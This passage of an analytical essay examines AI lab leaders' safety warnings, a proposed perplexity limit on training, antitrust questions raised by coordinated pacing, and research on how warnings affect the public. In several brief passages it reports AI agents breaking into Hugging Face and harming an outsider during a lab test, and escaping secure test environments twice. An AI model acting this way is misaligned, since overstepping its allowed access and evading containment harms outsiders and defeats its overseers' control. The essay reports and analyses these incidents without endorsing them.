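Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that customers can see, since a shopper will soon drop an agent that buys the wrong shoes. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed an outsider during a laboratory test, when there was no customer to complain. A criminal would also have no reason to drop a model that does what he asks. Huang, too, has an obvious interest in the outcome, since a slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

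### A limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist made a more technical proposal on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The more probability it gives to the tokens that do come next, the lower its perplexity. Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from getting better at predicting text.

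OpenAI published its own perplexity figures for the first time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These figures are logarithms, since perplexity can't be lower than 1. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

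He wants companies to promise not to go below a common limit until researchers can understand and monitor AI much better. One milestone could be a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, a method he expects to become less reliable. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Until the companies settle both, the proposal doesn't commit anyone, including OpenAI, to anything.

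Comparing companies' models by their average surprise per token is difficult because the models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models read the same sentence, and each has 12 units of surprise in total. A model that splits the sentence into 12 tokens scores 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into 16 scores 0.75. A rule against scoring below 0.8 would stop the second model and allow the first, though both predict the sentence equally well. Companies could avoid this problem by dividing total surprise by the number of characters instead.

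Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that such a limit would be good but not as good as other ways of slowing down. One of their worries is that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never learned to use the letter Z could be extremely capable but predict ordinary text poorly, so it might stay within the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses progress made after pretraining, including progress from the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent alarm.

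Publishing the figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because competitors can now see its progress more clearly. Pachocki admits this, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for sharing the figures "at a real cost to itself".

### Three explanations for the warnings

Company leaders may simply be afraid. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* discusses an earlier essay by Amodei and rejects the common suspicion that Amodei frightens people to protect his market position. Ojha sees him as someone unusually close to the frontier who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. Amodei's history supports this view, since he was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he had a company to promote.

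Another explanation is that warnings of danger help to sell AI. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise are alike in encouraging the belief that AI is immensely powerful. An investor who hears that a company's agents might soon take over the internet may well conclude that they could also run an accounts department. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay on AI's dangers also worked as a "positioning statement".

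ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, connects the warnings to the companies' planned stock-market listings and to the midterm elections. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that the companies are more comfortable discussing extinction than the harms AI does now, such as those from military systems that people already use to kill.

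The third explanation is that the companies want rules that suit them. The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which draws a comparison with American bans on alcohol. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the bans removed their legal competitors. Andreessen compared worried researchers to the Baptists, and AI executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups to the bootleggers. His firm invests in start-ups, so he has a financial interest too.

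Amodei mentions the accusation in his September essay. According to Lawfare, he repeatedly stresses that rules should be lighter for small companies that aren't at the frontier. This would spare most start-ups, but one trying to catch up with Anthropic would have to start paying for evaluators and audits just as it became a serious rival.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. His argument does not depend on anyone lying. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was about to sell shares based on a possible $30 trillion market. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Amodei says much the same when he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

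The three explanations are compatible. A chief executive can sincerely fear losing control of AI, notice that saying so impresses investors, and prefer the kind of regulation his company can most easily afford. The same person can therefore be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, although they are different people in Andreessen's story.

### Sincere but mistaken

The leaders could also be honest and wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world the way electricity did, over decades. They distinguish between building a better model, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. The last stage is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital, for example, has to test a system, retrain its staff and work out who is liable before it lets AI make decisions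 about patients. The delay gives people time to find and correct failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that companies can make a model safe by training it to refuse bad requests. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so the best defences are in email filters and web browsers. They want governments to make society more resilient. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

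Much of this still looks sensible. Software owners need to repair their flaws faster, whatever the laboratories decide. But the argument is weakest for the danger that worries lab staff most, because an AI company doesn't have a hospital's reasons for caution and can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends. Nor did anyone at Hugging Face choose to adopt the agents that broke into it. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy gives little protection against either danger.

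### How the conduct compares

The three explanations predict different behaviour, at least in part:

| Explanation | Conduct that would support it | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The fear is real | Giving up money or a lead before rivals agree to do the same | Warning the public and carrying on as before |
| Danger sells | Warnings that dwell on impressive abilities and arrive just before a launch or share sale | Publishing embarrassing failures, or announcing that a product will be late |
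| The rules would suit incumbents | Asking for rules that only large companies can afford, or fighting specific bills | Backing rules that weigh most on the company asking for them |

Anthropic has the stronger record of making sacrifices. It withheld Mythos Preview in the spring and delayed its next training run in November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees, who are among the scarcest resources an AI company has, from work that advances the frontier to projects such as alignment. Rivals had not agreed to match any of this, so Anthropic's fear is probably real, even though forecasters expect the training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

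An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out in September that the company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing for the second time, after agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Such a pause costs money, but it is weaker evidence of fear than a voluntary delay, because a company whose agents have escaped twice has little choice but to respond.

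Stock-market listings support the second explanation less than its supporters suggest. The September warnings came shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, but the company announced its training delay after the listing, when the news could hurt the share price. Both companies have also disclosed break-ins by their own agents. These incidents show that the agents are capable, but also that the companies failed to contain them, which could discourage a bank from letting an agent into its systems.

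OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in their lobbying. In 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was touring the world to call for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and then cautiously supported it, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and is now law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI.

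OpenAI now says it supports mandatory national rules and state laws that strengthen AI safety. This may be a real change of mind, since much happened between 2024 and September 2026. The company's sincerity will be easier to judge when Congress debates a specific bill and OpenAI's lobbyists have to say which clauses they can accept.

Amodei is already asking for rules that would bind Anthropic, including a compulsory wait at least four times as long as the company's own experimental one. The request is consistent with both real fear and self-interest, because a long wait sets a company back much less if its rivals must wait too. If the law covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own wait does, it would restrict the leading company most, which would be evidence against the third explanation. Amodei's support for export controls on China is evidence for that explanation,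 because the controls hold back some of his competitors, though he also has security reasons for wanting them.

John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar for its feature on *Pacing the Frontier* that he had been inclined to think the calls for a slowdown were "purely performative". He then decided that their sincerity almost didn't matter, because the American and Chinese governments both had enormous incentives to keep going. Strand is right that sincere executives can't slow the world down alone, but their motives still matter to legislators, who have to decide how far to trust the companies' account of which rules would work.

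### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition. The subscribers say the companies broke this law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which makes a paid subscription worth less. They want to represent all paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States.

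The plaintiffs' main evidence is public. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement with Amodei's essay the day he published it. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by lab employees. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. They don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

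Three social media posts agreeing with an essay seem weak evidence of an illegal deal. Private talks could matter more. OpenAI representatives later told reporters that the company had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development, according to ABC News. Whether such talks are illegal would depend on what the companies said and whether they agreed to anything.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Altman's approach is faster, and some of what he wants needs no exemption, since a company can publish its test results or invite evaluators in on its own. But a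 promise between rivals not to train beyond a common limit, as Pachocki proposes, is much closer to what the plaintiffs complain about.

The waiver is unlikely to come soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy". *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, includes antitrust experts' answers to a question from the Chamber. Most of those who answered also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety conversations are lawful without allowing companies to agree on prices or release dates.

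To show that they mean their warnings, the companies need to slow down together, because each says it can't safely slow down alone for long. But firmer commitments to one another strengthen the suit against them.

### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November, AI leaders argued about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (25 November 2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

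Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

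Amodei's distinction is good, though it gets harder to apply as the tasks get bigger. A passenger in a self-driving car has handed over life-or-death decisions but can still choose the destination. A government that let AI set its budget, because the AI was better at it, might have nobody left who understood the budget well enough to object. People could gradually lose control this way without any machine rebelling.

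The dispute is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's warnings are sincere. An employee can be terrified of AI that takes power by deceiving people and still hope that a trustworthy system will make some decisions better than people do. Altman and Wang also had something to gain from the argument, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the most careful of the leading companies and the dispute let its competitors sound more careful.

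### What warnings do to the people who hear them

Shoker's complaint about extinction talk is common. If people have limited attention for AI's dangers, stories about the end of the world could distract them from problems like biased hiring programs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

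The researchers ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Different participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Participants then reported how much various dangers worried them.

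In the experiments, headlines about existential risks from AI made participants more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. This is good evidence that individual readers don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

Shoker could still be right that the warnings displace other concerns within institutions, which an experiment on individual readers can't detect. A Senate committee can hold only so many hearings, and a newspaper has one front page. If the September essays took up a week of hearings that would otherwise have dealt with military AI, they displaced that issue even if no voter became less worried about it.

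Warnings may also affect specialists less than the public, since the warning in Field's small experiment hardly changed AI researchers' opinions. The difference is plausible, because someone who has worked on AI for ten years already has opinions about it, and one article adds little.

Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, argued there in September 2026 that admitting the danger raises public anxiety. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim. People who read that AI could be catastrophic became more concerned about catastrophe, at least while they were completing a questionnaire. But the study measured concern, which isn't quite the same as anxiety. In the Verasight poll, far more people were concerned about AI's risks than said AI made them anxious.

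Their experiments also varied the topic of the headlines but not who gave the warning, so they don't show whether an admission from someone who builds the technology frightens people more than the same words from a professor. It might, because people tend to believe admissions that seem to go against the speaker's interest. It might also reassure them that somebody responsible is paying attention, or sound like advertising. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by showing people the same warning under different names and asking about their anxiety and their trust in the speaker, immediately and a month later.

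The delay would matter because warnings can backfire. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, blames some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for talking about AI risk in quasi-religious language and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. Showing people headlines in a single session can't test this, and the polls don't settle it either. Pew's measure of concern was no higher in June 2026 than in 2023, despite three years of warnings. Opinion had turned more negative by October, but by then people had heard about real break-ins as well as the executives' essays, and a poll can't separate their effects.
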